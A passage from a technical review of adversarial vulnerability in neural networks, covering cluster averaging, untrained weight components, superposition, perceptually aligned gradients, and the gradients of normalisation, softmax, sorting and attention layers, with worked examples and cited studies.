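### Separating the clusters

More detailed labels can prevent the averaging. Li and colleagues trained a network to name the cluster of each example, then grouped the clusters into two classes after training. Each weight vector pointed at a single cluster centre, and the robust radius rose to order √n. Gradient descent found a robust solution in this case, but the detailed labels don't guarantee one, since other weights fit them perfectly and are still vulnerable.

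They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by merging the first five classes into one and the last five into another. In one experiment, they kept the features of a trained image classifier and retrained only its last two layers. With two labels, each weight vector had roughly equal cosines with the average features of all five classes on its side, while with ten labels it matched one class. In another experiment, they trained whole ResNet18 networks from scratch on merged CIFAR-10 classes and on odd and even MNIST digits. The networks trained with ten labels withstood l2 attacks better on both datasets, even when they only had to identify which of the two groups an image belonged to.

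Ordinary ten-class networks are still easy to fool, so separating the labelled classes is not enough to prevent this. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks also average the features within a class, which have no labels of their own.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, left the labels alone and changed the activation function. Their units output

ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖₂ᵖ⁻¹

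which is an ordinary ReLU for p = 1. For an input of length 1, it equals the ReLU's output times the (p − 1)th power of the cosine between w and x. Larger values of p therefore suppress the response to inputs that are far from w in angle. Each unit's gradient still lies along its weight vector, but training leads to different weight vectors.

When the initial weights are very small, the weight vectors turn first and grow later. While they turn, each example that activates a unit pulls or pushes the unit's direction with a strength proportional to the (p − 1)th power of the cosine between them. Suppose a positive unit has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two perpendicular positive centres, so it lies 37 degrees from the first. With p = 1, both centres pull equally and their sum lies at 45 degrees, so the unit turns away from the nearer centre and towards the average. With p = 3, the pulls are in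 the ratio 0.64 to 0.36 and their sum lies 29 degrees from the first centre, so the unit turns towards that centre. With p = 2, the sum lies in the unit's current direction, so the unit does not turn.

The averaging network also needs smaller parameters than the network with one unit per cluster when p is below 2, and larger ones when p is above 2. In the 100-cluster example with these activation functions and no biases, the averaging network needs a sum of squared parameters of 2.8 for p = 1, 2.0 for p = 2 and 1.4 for p = 3. The network with one unit per cluster needs 20, 2.0 and 0.2.

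For cluster centres of length 1, Min and Vidal proved that the averaging classifier fails at a radius of about 1/√k, while a classifier with one unit per cluster and p of at least 2 withstands perturbations of up to about 0.71. The bound covers every perturbation up to that size, so the gain isn't gradient masking. However, the proof is for classifiers they constructed by hand. They conjecture that training reaches these classifiers when p is at least 3, but they proved only a partial result about the first phase of training.

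Their experiment with 2,000 units and ten clusters supports the conjecture. The dominant units pointed along the two averages with p = 1 but at the individual centres with p = 3, and the p = 3 network was much more robust. When they trained networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, robustness again rose with p, and accuracy on unperturbed digits improved slightly. However, the units had not learned individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement on real images.

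### Components that training never changes

If every training input is zero along some direction, the update rule never changes the weight vectors along that direction, so they keep their random initial components there. These components don't affect the network's output or loss on the data, but an attacker can still use them by perturbing an input along that direction.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out the effect for data that lie in a flat subspace of the input space. They drew the initial weights with the usual variance of 1/n, trained only the first layer and looked at the part of the input gradient perpendicular to the data. Its length is, with high probability, at least

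√(½ · share of units that are active · share of dimensions that the data leave out)

If half the units are active and the data span only 20% of the dimensions, the bound is 0.45, compared with a length of about 0.71 for the whole gradient of a wide random ReLU network with this initialisation. Much of that random gradient remains however long the network is trained.

A perturbation along this part of the gradient looks like noise because it is a sum of initial weights. It also moves the image away from all real examples, including those of the class that the network then predicts. In the earlier example of a unit with weights (1, 5) and data on the first axis, gradient descent could not have changed the weight of 5, so 5 would have to be its initial value.

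The perturbation is short because training stops raising the output while it is still much smaller than the length of the input. The loss gradient shrinks exponentially as the output grows, so for the training examples closest to the boundary the output reaches at most the order of (log n)², while the input has length √n. When the perpendicular gradient has constant length, a perturbation about as large as the output should change the output's sign.

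Melamed and colleagues proved that such a perturbation exists and that the same direction, up to sign, works for every input in the subspace. This direction is the sum of the untrained parts of all units' weight vectors, whether or not the units are active, with each part multiplied by the sign of its unit's readout weight. The proof requires many more unused dimensions than hidden units. For an input the size of an MNIST digit, this requirement would allow at most three hidden units, so the evidence for larger networks comes from experiments.

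They projected MNIST onto a 32-dimensional subspace and trained three-layer networks on it, after dividing the first layer's initial weights by various factors. With smaller initial weights, PGD needed larger perturbations to change the predicted label, both when unconstrained and when restricted to directions perpendicular to the subspace. The size needed within the subspace barely changed. The initial weights therefore mainly affected robustness in directions absent from the training data, as the theory predicts.

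Weight decay also shrinks the unused components, because it multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step and training on the data doesn't restore these components. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, they shrink to less than 1% of their initial size after 100,000 steps.

Real images lie close to a flat subspace, though not exactly in one. Melamed and colleagues found that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and 216 directions account for 95% in CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. Training changes the weights only slowly along the remaining directions, because the inputs have small components there.

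### Overlapping features in a narrow layer

Clusters at right angles to one another need at least as many dimensions as clusters, and deeper layers often have fewer. ResNet-18, for example, computes the logits of 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers. A network can still represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. As long as few features are active at once, the overlaps do little harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary inputs never contain.

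Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied the simplest case, a linear encoder followed by a linear readout. The encoder turns the input into a shorter list h = W_e x, and the logit of class c is w_c·h. An attacker who wants to replace class j by class k has to raise the difference of their logits, (w_k − w_j)·h. The perturbation δ changes h by W_e δ, so it changes this difference by

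(w_k − w_j)·W_e δ = [W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)]·δ

The right-hand side has the form w·δ, as for a single linear unit whose weight vector is W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). The best l2 perturbation therefore points along it:

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Each coordinate δᵢ of the perturbation is proportional to vᵢ·(w_k − w_j), where vᵢ is column i of W_e, the direction in which input i moves h. If vᵢ is not orthogonal to w_k − w_j, the attacker changes input i even when that input has nothing to do with either class.

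In a simple example, a network receives four inputs, each the evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A two-dimensional layer assigns these inputs the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the readout uses the same four vectors. For the input (0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3), h is (0.7, 0.1) and the network correctly chooses class 1. For a change from class 1 to class 2, the formula gives a perturbation δ proportional to (−1, 1, 1, −1).

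With steps of 0.16, the input becomes (0.64, 0.56, 0.26, 0.14). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but h is now (0.38, 0.42), so the network chooses class 2. Half of the shift toward class 2 came from changing the third and fourth inputs, which don't affect whether class 1 or class 2 has more evidence. If the layer had four perpendicular directions, the network would change its answer only when the second input exceeded the first.

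Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on a larger version of this task, with several inputs per class, and attacked them with l2 PGD. The average cosine between PGD's perturbations and the formula was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, while random directions gave 0. This confirms the derivation, but any linear network would show such agreement, with or without superposition. The cosine can be below 1 because PGD raises the loss, which depends on all the logits, whereas the formula uses only two.

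Their experiments that changed the overlap itself are better evidence for the role of superposition. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer, which is impossible when the network computes the evidence for each class without interference. With the number of dimensions fixed, accuracy under attack fell steadily as they added classes. When they forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

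They also varied which inputs tended to occur together in the training data. When the inputs were independent, the feature directions could settle into a different arrangement in each training run, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When all the classes were strongly correlated, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. Rotating all the directions in h together makes no difference, because the formula depends only on their inner products.

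### Superposition in image classifiers

For real images, there is no formula for the correct class, and the path from pixels to h is nonlinear. Stevinson and colleagues therefore examined how attacks affect classes other than the source and target. They inserted a narrow layer before the readout of a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers. For each successful attack from class s to class t, they used the overlap w_c·(w_t − w_s) to predict how much the perturbation should raise or lower the logit of every other class c, and compared this prediction with the change calculated from that logit's gradient.

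On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions, 0.81 with 3, 0.59 with 5, and 0.16 with 10 (one per class). On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

The high figure for two dimensions is less surprising because a successful attack has to move h towards the target class and away from the original one, and in a plane there is little room to do so without the predicted side effects. The low figure for ten dimensions also comes from successful attacks, so the ten-class network was still vulnerable even though the overlaps between its class vectors explained little about the perturbations.

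A network can also have few effective dimensions without a narrow layer. In a transformer with 384 dimensions, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay may therefore have opposite effects in different layers, removing leftover components from the first layer but crowding features together in later ones. It is unclear which effect matters more for robustness, because the correlation describes the structure of the attacks, not how large they must be to succeed.

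Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether robustness also affects superposition. Their toy networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructed them. When features were rarer, the networks represented more of them and were generally more vulnerable. But vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs, as in the four-class example, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Adversarial training reduced the number of features the networks represented, and an ordinary network had about twice as much overlap between features as a robust one.

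Superposition is harder to measure in a real network because nobody knows the full list of its features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt activity more accurately for adversarially trained ResNet18 networks than for an ordinary one. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but activity that varies along fewer directions might also be easier to rebuild.

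The title of their paper is stronger than their evidence supports. They could not directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, and they present superposition as one cause of adversarial vulnerability, possibly the main one. Stevinson and colleagues more cautiously conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The two-unit averaging network supports their conclusion, because it is vulnerable even though its two weight vectors are perpendicular.

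### Why adversarially trained networks have recognisable gradients

Repeatedly changing an image along the gradient of a class in an ordinary network usually produces a grainy version of the original. In an adversarially trained network, the same procedure produces something that looks like the class, such as a dog's face. Researchers call gradients with this property perceptually aligned.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found perceptually aligned gradients in networks that use randomised smoothing too, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of the input. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports them after adversarial training with perturbations too small to give much robustness. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually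 Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly to have such gradients and found that they became more robust.

Robust training can remove irrelevant components from a gradient, as a single unit shows. When perturbations have l2 norm at most ε, the worst-case loss of a linear classifier is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₂ − yz)). Any component of w perpendicular to the data increases ‖w‖₂ without changing z on any example. Training on the worst-case loss therefore removes this component, whereas ordinary training leaves it unchanged. For weights of (1, 5) and data on the first axis, dropping the second weight reduces ε‖w‖₂ from 0.51 to 0.1 at ε = 0.1, with no loss of accuracy. The remaining weight vector is a weighted sum of training images.

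Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, extended this reasoning to networks and to curved sets of images. At each image, they split the gradient into parts along and perpendicular to the set of realistic images. Small random noise δ changes the output by about ∇f·δ, and the average square of this change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If the noise is only perpendicular to the set, the average square is proportional to the squared length of the gradient's perpendicular part. So if a network hardly reacts to unrealistic changes, its gradient points almost entirely towards realistic ones.

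This equivalence doesn't explain why robust training favours such networks. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a penalty on the gradient's length treats both parts of the gradient alike, but the classification loss does not. The network has to respond to some realistic changes to tell the classes apart. Responding to changes that never occur in the data does not lower the classification loss, so the penalty can remove that sensitivity without raising that loss.

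They also proved that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that outputs the true probability of each class, point only along the features that distinguish the classes, so a background unrelated to the label does not appear in them. To test this in trained networks, they added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as an irrelevant feature. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained one.

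In their main experiments, they trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, each at many strengths. They estimated the realistic directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. Without robust training, the networks were more sensitive to unrealistic changes than to realistic ones. As training became stronger, sensitivity to unrealistic changes fell while sensitivity to realistic ones stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity to realistic changes also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply.

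Srinivas and colleagues measured how recognisable the gradients were by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that can indicate which small changes make a picture more probable. The resemblance was greatest at intermediate strengths of robust training, where the networks were still accurate but had lost most of their sensitivity to unrealistic changes. It declined under very strong training, which would not be expected if gradients simply became clearer with more robustness. Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous proof that robust training produces the effect in deep networks, and the diffusion model is only a stand-in for an ideal classifier.

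Superposition could also account for some of the noise. In the four-class example, the best perturbation changes all four inputs by the same amount, so a picture of it would mix evidence for four classes. With hundreds of overlapping features, the mixture might look like noise even if each feature were recognisable. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training seems to reduce superposition, which would then help explain why the gradients become clearer, although they did not test this link directly.

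Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, imposed a simpler kind of alignment. They trained small CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty for any loss gradient not parallel to the input, which would make the gradient a scaled copy of the image, and they applied the same penalty to the next two layers. The networks withstood several standard attacks better than adversarially trained ones. The cosine between gradient and input reached about 0.94 on training images but only about 0.54 on new images.

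## Layers in which units affect one another

With a pointwise activation function, a unit's gradient lies along its own weight vector. In a layer whose units affect one another, the gradient also includes other units' weight vectors, in proportions that usually depend on the input.

### The gradient of a coupled unit

Let z = Wx + b be the list of a layer's pre-activations, where row j of the matrix W is the weight vector wⱼ. A function G turns the whole list into outputs, so that aₖ = Gₖ(z). A small perturbation δ changes each pre-activation zⱼ by wⱼ·δ, and each of these changes can affect aₖ. The chain rule adds up the effects:

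∇aₖ = Σⱼ (∂Gₖ/∂zⱼ) wⱼ

In matrix form, the layer's Jacobian is the Jacobian of G multiplied by W. *Derivatives and Inverse of Cascaded Linear+Nonlinear Neural Models* (Martinez-Garcia, Cyriac and colleagues, 2017) uses this rule for models of human vision that chain several such layers.

If G is pointwise, its Jacobian is diagonal, so the sum has a single term and the gradient is g'(zₖ)wₖ as before. A nonzero off-diagonal entry adds a multiple of another unit's weight vector, so the gradient is generally no longer parallel to wₖ. It still lies in the span of the layer's weight vectors.

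A unit's iso-response surfaces curve only if its gradient mixes the weight vectors in proportions that change with the input. For example, if unit 1 outputs g(z₁ − 0.5z₂), its gradient is turned away from w₁ but always lies along w₁ − 0.5w₂. Its iso-response surfaces are therefore flat, and it is equivalent to a pointwise unit with weight vector w₁ − 0.5w₂.

Paiton and colleagues give a reason to expect curvature in large layers. When a layer has more units than input coordinates, its weight vectors usually span the input space, so any perturbation changes the pre-activation of at least one unit. A coupled unit's output generally depends on the pre-activations of other units as well as its own, so it is usually not constant along any straight line.

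Martinez-Garcia and colleagues relate the rule to the receptive field, the pattern to which a nerve cell responds. For a coupled unit, the pattern that best describes the response to small changes is a row of the layer's Jacobian, and this row differs from image to image.

### Divisive normalisation

With an exponent of 2, one common form of divisive normalisation is

aₖ = zₖ²/Dₖ, with Dₖ = β + Σⱼ Hₖⱼzⱼ²

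where β is a positive constant and Hₖⱼ is the strength with which unit j suppresses unit k. Differentiating gives

∇aₖ = (2/Dₖ)·(zₖwₖ − aₖ Σⱼ Hₖⱼzⱼwⱼ)

The gradient subtracts each competitor's weight vector in proportion to that competitor's pre-activation. An attacker can therefore raise aₖ by driving unit k more strongly or by suppressing its competitors, and the gradient combines the two. The sum also includes unit k, so a strongly active unit partly suppresses itself, which shortens the gradient.

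For a numerical example, let w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), with no biases and with β and all the suppression strengths equal to 1:

a₁ = z₁²/(1 + z₁² + z₂²)

Both pre-activations are 2, so the denominator is 9 and the output is 0.444. The derivative of a₁ is 20/81 with respect to z₁ and −16/81 with respect to z₂. The gradient is therefore

∇a₁ = 0.247w₁ − 0.198w₂ ≈ (0.128, −0.158)

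which points 51 degrees away from w₁. A step of length 0.1 along this gradient raises the output by 0.020, while a step of the same length along w₁ raises it by only 0.012. A step of 0.1 along (0, 1), which is perpendicular to w₁ and would leave a pointwise unit unchanged, lowers the output by 0.016.

The angle depends on the strength of the input as well as its direction. For the weak input (0.2, 0.1), the gradient is only 2 degrees from w₁, because the constant 1 dominates the denominator and the competing unit has little effect on the output. For the strong input (20, 10), the angle is 63 degrees, because the constant is negligible and the output depends almost entirely on the ratio of z₁ to z₂. Scaling the input doesn't change this ratio, so the gradient is nearly perpendicular to x.

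The gradient can point more than 90 degrees away from w₁. At x = (4, −2), the pre-activations are z₁ = 4 and z₂ = 0.8, and the angle is 96 degrees. A step along the gradient lowers z₁ slightly but raises a₁, because it lowers z₂ proportionally much more.

Paiton and colleagues expect an attack on a single coupled unit to move toward its weight vector and then along it, if the iso-response surfaces bend away from the origin around that vector. Under divisive normalisation, the surfaces bend this way when the competitors' weight vectors are perpendicular to w₁. Here w₂ is not perpendicular to w₁, and the surfaces bend around the line where z₂ = 0 instead. An attack that keeps following the gradient eventually moves along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to w₂ and 37 degrees from w₁. The weight vector of a coupled unit therefore need not be its preferred direction for large perturbations.

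### Softmax

Let pₖ be the probability that softmax assigns to unit k. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, gives the derivatives entry by entry: ∂pₖ/∂zⱼ is pₖ(1 − pₖ) for j = k and −pₖpⱼ otherwise. Inserting these into the general rule gives

∇pₖ = pₖ(wₖ − Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ)

The sum is the average of all the weight vectors, weighted by the current probabilities. It contains wₖ itself, and separating that term makes the formula easier to read:

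∇pₖ = pₖ(1 − pₖ)(wₖ − mₖ)

The vector mₖ is the average of the other units' weight vectors, each weighted by its unit's share of the remaining probability. The factor pₖ(1 − pₖ) is the slope of a sigmoid, so the gradient resembles that of a single sigmoid unit with weight vector wₖ − mₖ, except that mₖ can change with the input.

With only two units, each has a single competitor, so mₖ cannot change. The probability p₁ is then exactly a sigmoid of z₁ − z₂, its gradient always lies along w₁ − w₂, and its iso-response surfaces are flat. In the example, ∇p₁ at (2, 1) is (0.1, −0.2), which is 63 degrees from w₁.

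Adding a third unit introduces curvature. If that unit's weight vector is (0, 1), the gradient of p₁ lies between the directions of w₁ − w₂ and w₁ − w₃, which are 63 and 45 degrees from w₁. It is closer to the direction for the competing unit with the higher probability. When one competing unit has nearly all the remaining probability, the attack direction is close to the difference between w₁ and that unit's weight vector, as in the formula of Stevinson and colleagues for replacing one class with another.

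Raising all the pre-activations equally does not change the softmax output. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, shows this by deriving that if v is a small change in the pre-activations and J is the softmax Jacobian, then v·Jv equals the variance of the entries of v when entry i has probability pᵢ. The variance is zero if all the entries are equal. It is also close to zero for any v if one unit has nearly all the probability, and the gradient then almost vanishes.

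### RMS and layer normalisation

RMS normalisation divides every pre-activation in a layer of d units by their root mean square, so that the output always has length √d:

a = √d·z/‖z‖₂

*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives the partial derivatives. With ẑ for z rescaled to length 1, they give

∇aₖ = (√d/‖z‖₂)·(wₖ − ẑₖ Σⱼ ẑⱼwⱼ)

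The subtraction removes the effect of any change that scales all the pre-activations by the same factor, since the division would cancel it. If the layer has no biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every pre-activation by that number. Moving along x therefore does not change the response, so the gradient is perpendicular to x and the iso-response surfaces are made of rays from the origin.

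The same holds for every output of a network that starts with such a layer. In a ReLU network without biases, by contrast, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, so the gradient can be perpendicular to the input only when the output is zero. An attacker may then gain something by brightening or darkening the whole image, which has no effect on a network that starts with a normalisation layer without biases.

If W is an orthogonal matrix, the subtraction removes the component of wₖ along x, which turns the unit's gradient by the angle whose sine is |ẑₖ|. In a layer of 256 units, |ẑₖ| is typically about 1/16, so the gradient turns by less than 4 degrees. For a unit with ẑₖ = 0.9, it would turn by 64 degrees. In a wide layer, this coupling therefore matters mainly for a unit that accounts for much of the layer's activity.

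In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) separated the effect of the subtraction from that of the division in randomly initialised residual networks 256 units wide. Everett measured the effective rank of the input-output Jacobian, roughly the number of directions in which the network still responds to its input. Treating the divisor as a constant when computing gradients keeps the division but removes the subtraction. With this change, the effective rank collapsed with depth just as it did with ordinary RMS normalisation. The subtraction accounted for a loss of at most 0.4% of the full rank, or about one direction in 256.

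Layer normalisation first subtracts the mean of the pre-activations and then divides by their standard deviation σ. Its gradient is

∇aₖ = (1/σ)·(wₖ − w̄ − (aₖ/d) Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ)

where w̄ is the average weight vector of the layer. Subtracting w̄ removes the effect of raising all the pre-activations equally, and the last term removes the effect of stretching their differences from the mean. A proof in *KiteNorm* (2026) shows that these two directions are perpendicular, so the Jacobian of the normalisation deletes exactly two of the d directions and multiplies the rest by 1/σ. With d = 2 nothing is left. The two outputs are always 1 and −1 in some order, and their gradients are zero wherever they are defined.

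An attacker who backpropagates through a normalisation layer has to include these subtractions. Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026) show in *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* how different the gradients can be without them. They trained inhibitory units, which can only suppress others, to normalise the activity of a small network that classified pictures of clothing under varying brightness. The activity came to resemble that of a network with built-in layer normalisation, but the weight updates did not, because the gradient calculation treated the inhibition as fixed. Accuracy was also lower until they applied the full gradient formula, and subtracting the mean from the gradient was enough to restore accuracy.

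That result concerns learning, and the brightness shifts favour any method that subtracts a mean. But the result also shows that backpropagation can return different directions for two layers with similar outputs, depending on whether it treats the coupling as part of the function.

### Winner-take-all and sorting layers

In a winner-take-all layer, the unit with the largest pre-activation keeps its value and all the others output 0. As long as the same unit wins, the layer's Jacobian has a single 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The winner's gradient is its weight vector, and the losers' gradients are zero. The coupling is visible only at the boundary between two units' regions, where their pre-activations are equal (zₖ = zⱼ).

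In the example, (2, 1) lies on that boundary. At the nearby input (2, 0.9), unit 1 wins with 2 against 1.92, and its gradient is (1, 0). An attacker who follows this gradient downhill to silence unit 1 has to move 0.2 before unit 2 takes over. The shortest route to the boundary, along w₂ − w₁, is only 0.09 long, and crossing the boundary makes unit 1's output drop from 1.96 to 0. The gradient of unit 1 contains no information about how near this boundary is, so a winner-take-all layer can cause gradient masking.

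Softer versions avoid the jump. *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras, 2024) uses a layer that multiplies each pre-activation by 1 + pₖ, where pₖ is its softmax probability. At (2, 1), the gradient of unit 1 is 2w₁ − 0.5w₂ = (1.7, −0.4), which is 13 degrees from w₁ and 1.75 times as long. Competition between units can therefore lengthen a gradient as well as shorten it. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras wanted this amplification because it makes the winning unit's weights change more during training.

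A sorting layer keeps all the values and only changes their order. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) describes GroupSort, which divides the units into groups and sorts the pre-activations within each group. With groups of two, the outputs are the larger and the smaller of each pair. The Jacobian of the sort with respect to the pre-activations is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in every row and column, so the gradient of each output with respect to the layer's input is the weight vector of the unit whose pre-activation has that rank.

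The larger of z₁ and z₂ has gradient w₁ on one side of the boundary and w₂ on the other. Its iso-response line consists of two straight pieces that meet at the boundary, where the gradient turns by 53 degrees, the angle between the two weight vectors. Unlike the output of a winner-take-all unit, the larger value does not jump there.

Softmax and RMS normalisation have symmetric Jacobians, so zⱼ affects output k as much as zₖ affects output j. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) points out that sorting groups of three or more units can break this symmetry. If sorting three values moves each of them to a new position, the first output may depend on the second unit while the second output depends on the third.

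### Gradient length

The table gives the length of unit 1's gradient for the same two weight vectors at three inputs. The sorting row instead gives the gradient length of the larger of the two outputs. The units tie at (2, 1), so the value there applies to either side of the boundary.

| Layer | Length at (2, 1) | Length at (4, −2) | Length at (8, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divisive normalisation | 0.204 | 0.066 | 0.039 |
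| RMS normalisation | 0.224 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Softmax | 0.224 | 0.034 | 0.0015 |
| Sorting | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the input from (4, −2) to (8, −4) halves the gradient of the RMS unit. Doubling the perturbation as well leaves its effect unchanged, so the unit is equally robust relative to the size of its input. With a perturbation of fixed size, however, larger inputs are harder to attack than smaller ones. The gradient of RMS normalisation would grow without limit near x = 0, but in practice a small constant in the denominator prevents this. Divisive normalisation has such a constant in its definition.

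The gradient of softmax shrinks much faster. At (4, −2), p₁ is 0.96, and doubling the input makes the gradient 23 times shorter. Softmax saturates here as a sigmoid does, which can mask gradients in the same way. Nair proved that, in any lp norm, the change in the probabilities is at most half the change in the pre-activations. Many earlier papers had assumed a limit of 1. The response comes close to the limit of one half when two units share nearly all the probability equally.

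Sorting never shortens a gradient during backpropagation, because a permutation only reorders its entries. Anil and colleagues wanted this property for networks with a guaranteed limit on sensitivity, although it may seem to help an attacker. If no layer can lengthen a perturbation, one of l2 length ε changes the network's output by at most ε. This guarantee is useful only if the network's outputs differ widely between classes, which they cannot do if gradients shrink at every layer.

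Pointwise activation functions have a proven disadvantage. Suppose that none of a network's weight matrices can lengthen a vector, and that each activation function is pointwise and monotonic with a slope of at most 1. If the gradient of the network's output has length 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear.

The absolute value |x| is an example of the problem. A first layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 is as large as the limit allows. With ReLU units and readout weights of 1/√2, the output is |x|/2, which has half the intended slope because one of the two units is always inactive. If the layer instead sorts its two values in descending order, readout weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 give exactly |x|. In experiments, ReLU networks trained under such limits kept most of their units active most of the time, which preserved the gradient but made the networks more nearly linear.

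Limits on individual layers do not always prevent a stack of normalisation layers from becoming very sensitive to its input. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) studied batch normalisation, whose division couples the examples in a batch, whereas RMS normalisation couples the units in a layer. It proved that for any depth there are orthogonal weight matrices, which cannot lengthen any vector, such that the network's greatest sensitivity to its input grows exponentially with depth, even with no nonlinearity other than the normalisation.

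The proof compares two almost identical batches. The examples in the first are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them cancels out, while a tiny perturbation breaks the dependence in the second. No layer can make the examples in the first batch independent, but the repeated division magnifies the perturbation in the second until its examples are clearly independent, so the two batches produce outputs that are far apart.

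RMS normalisation cannot produce this effect with orthogonal weights and no other nonlinearity. The first layer gives the vector a length of √d, and orthogonal weights preserve that length, so every later layer divides by 1. The theorem is also about the worst case, with weights chosen to produce it. It does not cover batch normalisation after training, when stored averages usually replace the batch statistics and so remove the coupling.

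### Attention

The attention layers of transformers contain a softmax but do not quite fit the form G(Wx). Their input is a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image, and each token i is a vector xᵢ. The layer computes a score for every pair of tokens from an inner product between linear transformations of xᵢ and xⱼ. For each token i, a softmax turns the scores into attention weights Pᵢⱼ, and the output is the weighted average

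yᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ, the value vector, is another linear transformation of xⱼ.

If an attacker changes only xⱼ, the score between token j and a different token i is linear in xⱼ, as in an ordinary unit. But the weight vector for this score is a transformation of xᵢ, so it depends on the input. When all token vectors grow longer, their scores grow with the square of their length, as does the effect of a change in direction on the scores. The sensitivity of dot-product attention is therefore unbounded over all possible inputs, although that of softmax alone is bounded.

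A perturbation of xⱼ can change the output by changing the value vector vⱼ or by redistributing the attention weights. For two tokens with weights p and 1 − p, the derivative of the output with respect to the difference in their scores is p(1 − p)(v₁ − v₂). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when attention is evenly split and about 0.01 when one token has 99% of it. Redistribution therefore matters most when attention is evenly split between tokens with very different value vectors.

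Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, turned this observation into a limit for any number of tokens. Write ‖·‖ for the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. For one attention head (a single set of attention weights), the Jacobian J satisfies

‖J‖ ≤ ‖W_V‖·(‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖·maxᵢ‖Mᵢ‖)

where W_V produces the value vectors, P contains the attention weights, X contains the tokens, A combines the matrices that produce the scores, and Mᵢ is the softmax Jacobian for token i. The term with ‖P‖ limits the effect through the values, and the other term limits the effect of redistribution. Earlier limits used only the sizes of the weights and inputs, so they could not distinguish a decided layer from an undecided one.

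If the two largest attention weights in a row are p and q, then ‖Mᵢ‖ is at most p(1 − p + q). In a large vision transformer, this bound differed from the true value by 3.5% on average. The bound is zero when one token receives all the attention and 1/N when N tokens share it equally. Spreading attention evenly over a long sequence therefore makes Mᵢ small, but ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to N and cancel this reduction, which does not happen when attention is concentrated. Yudin and colleagues also used the bound as a training penalty, which reduced the sensitivity of whole networks.

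Attention also determines which tokens receive the largest gradients. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, point out that the gradient with respect to a value vector is

∇L(vⱼ) = Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ∇L(yᵢ)

so a token to which many others attend collects gradients from all of them. In language models this is often the first token. In the models they measured, the gradient at the first token, taken just after the normalisation that precedes attention, was typically 10 to 100 times as large as the average over the next 31 tokens.

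Most of this excess disappears one step further back, where RMS normalisation divides the gradient by roughly the size of the first token's activation, which is usually extremely large. Chen and colleagues suspected that training produces these large activations because they shrink the gradient. When they trained models with a modification that weakened the gradients flowing through the value vectors, the first token still received much of the attention, but its activation stayed far smaller. They measured gradients of the training loss rather than attacks, but an attacker's gradient passes through the same Jacobians. A token's influence on the output therefore depends on how much attention it receives and how large its activation was before normalisation.

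## Sparse coding networks with lateral inhibition

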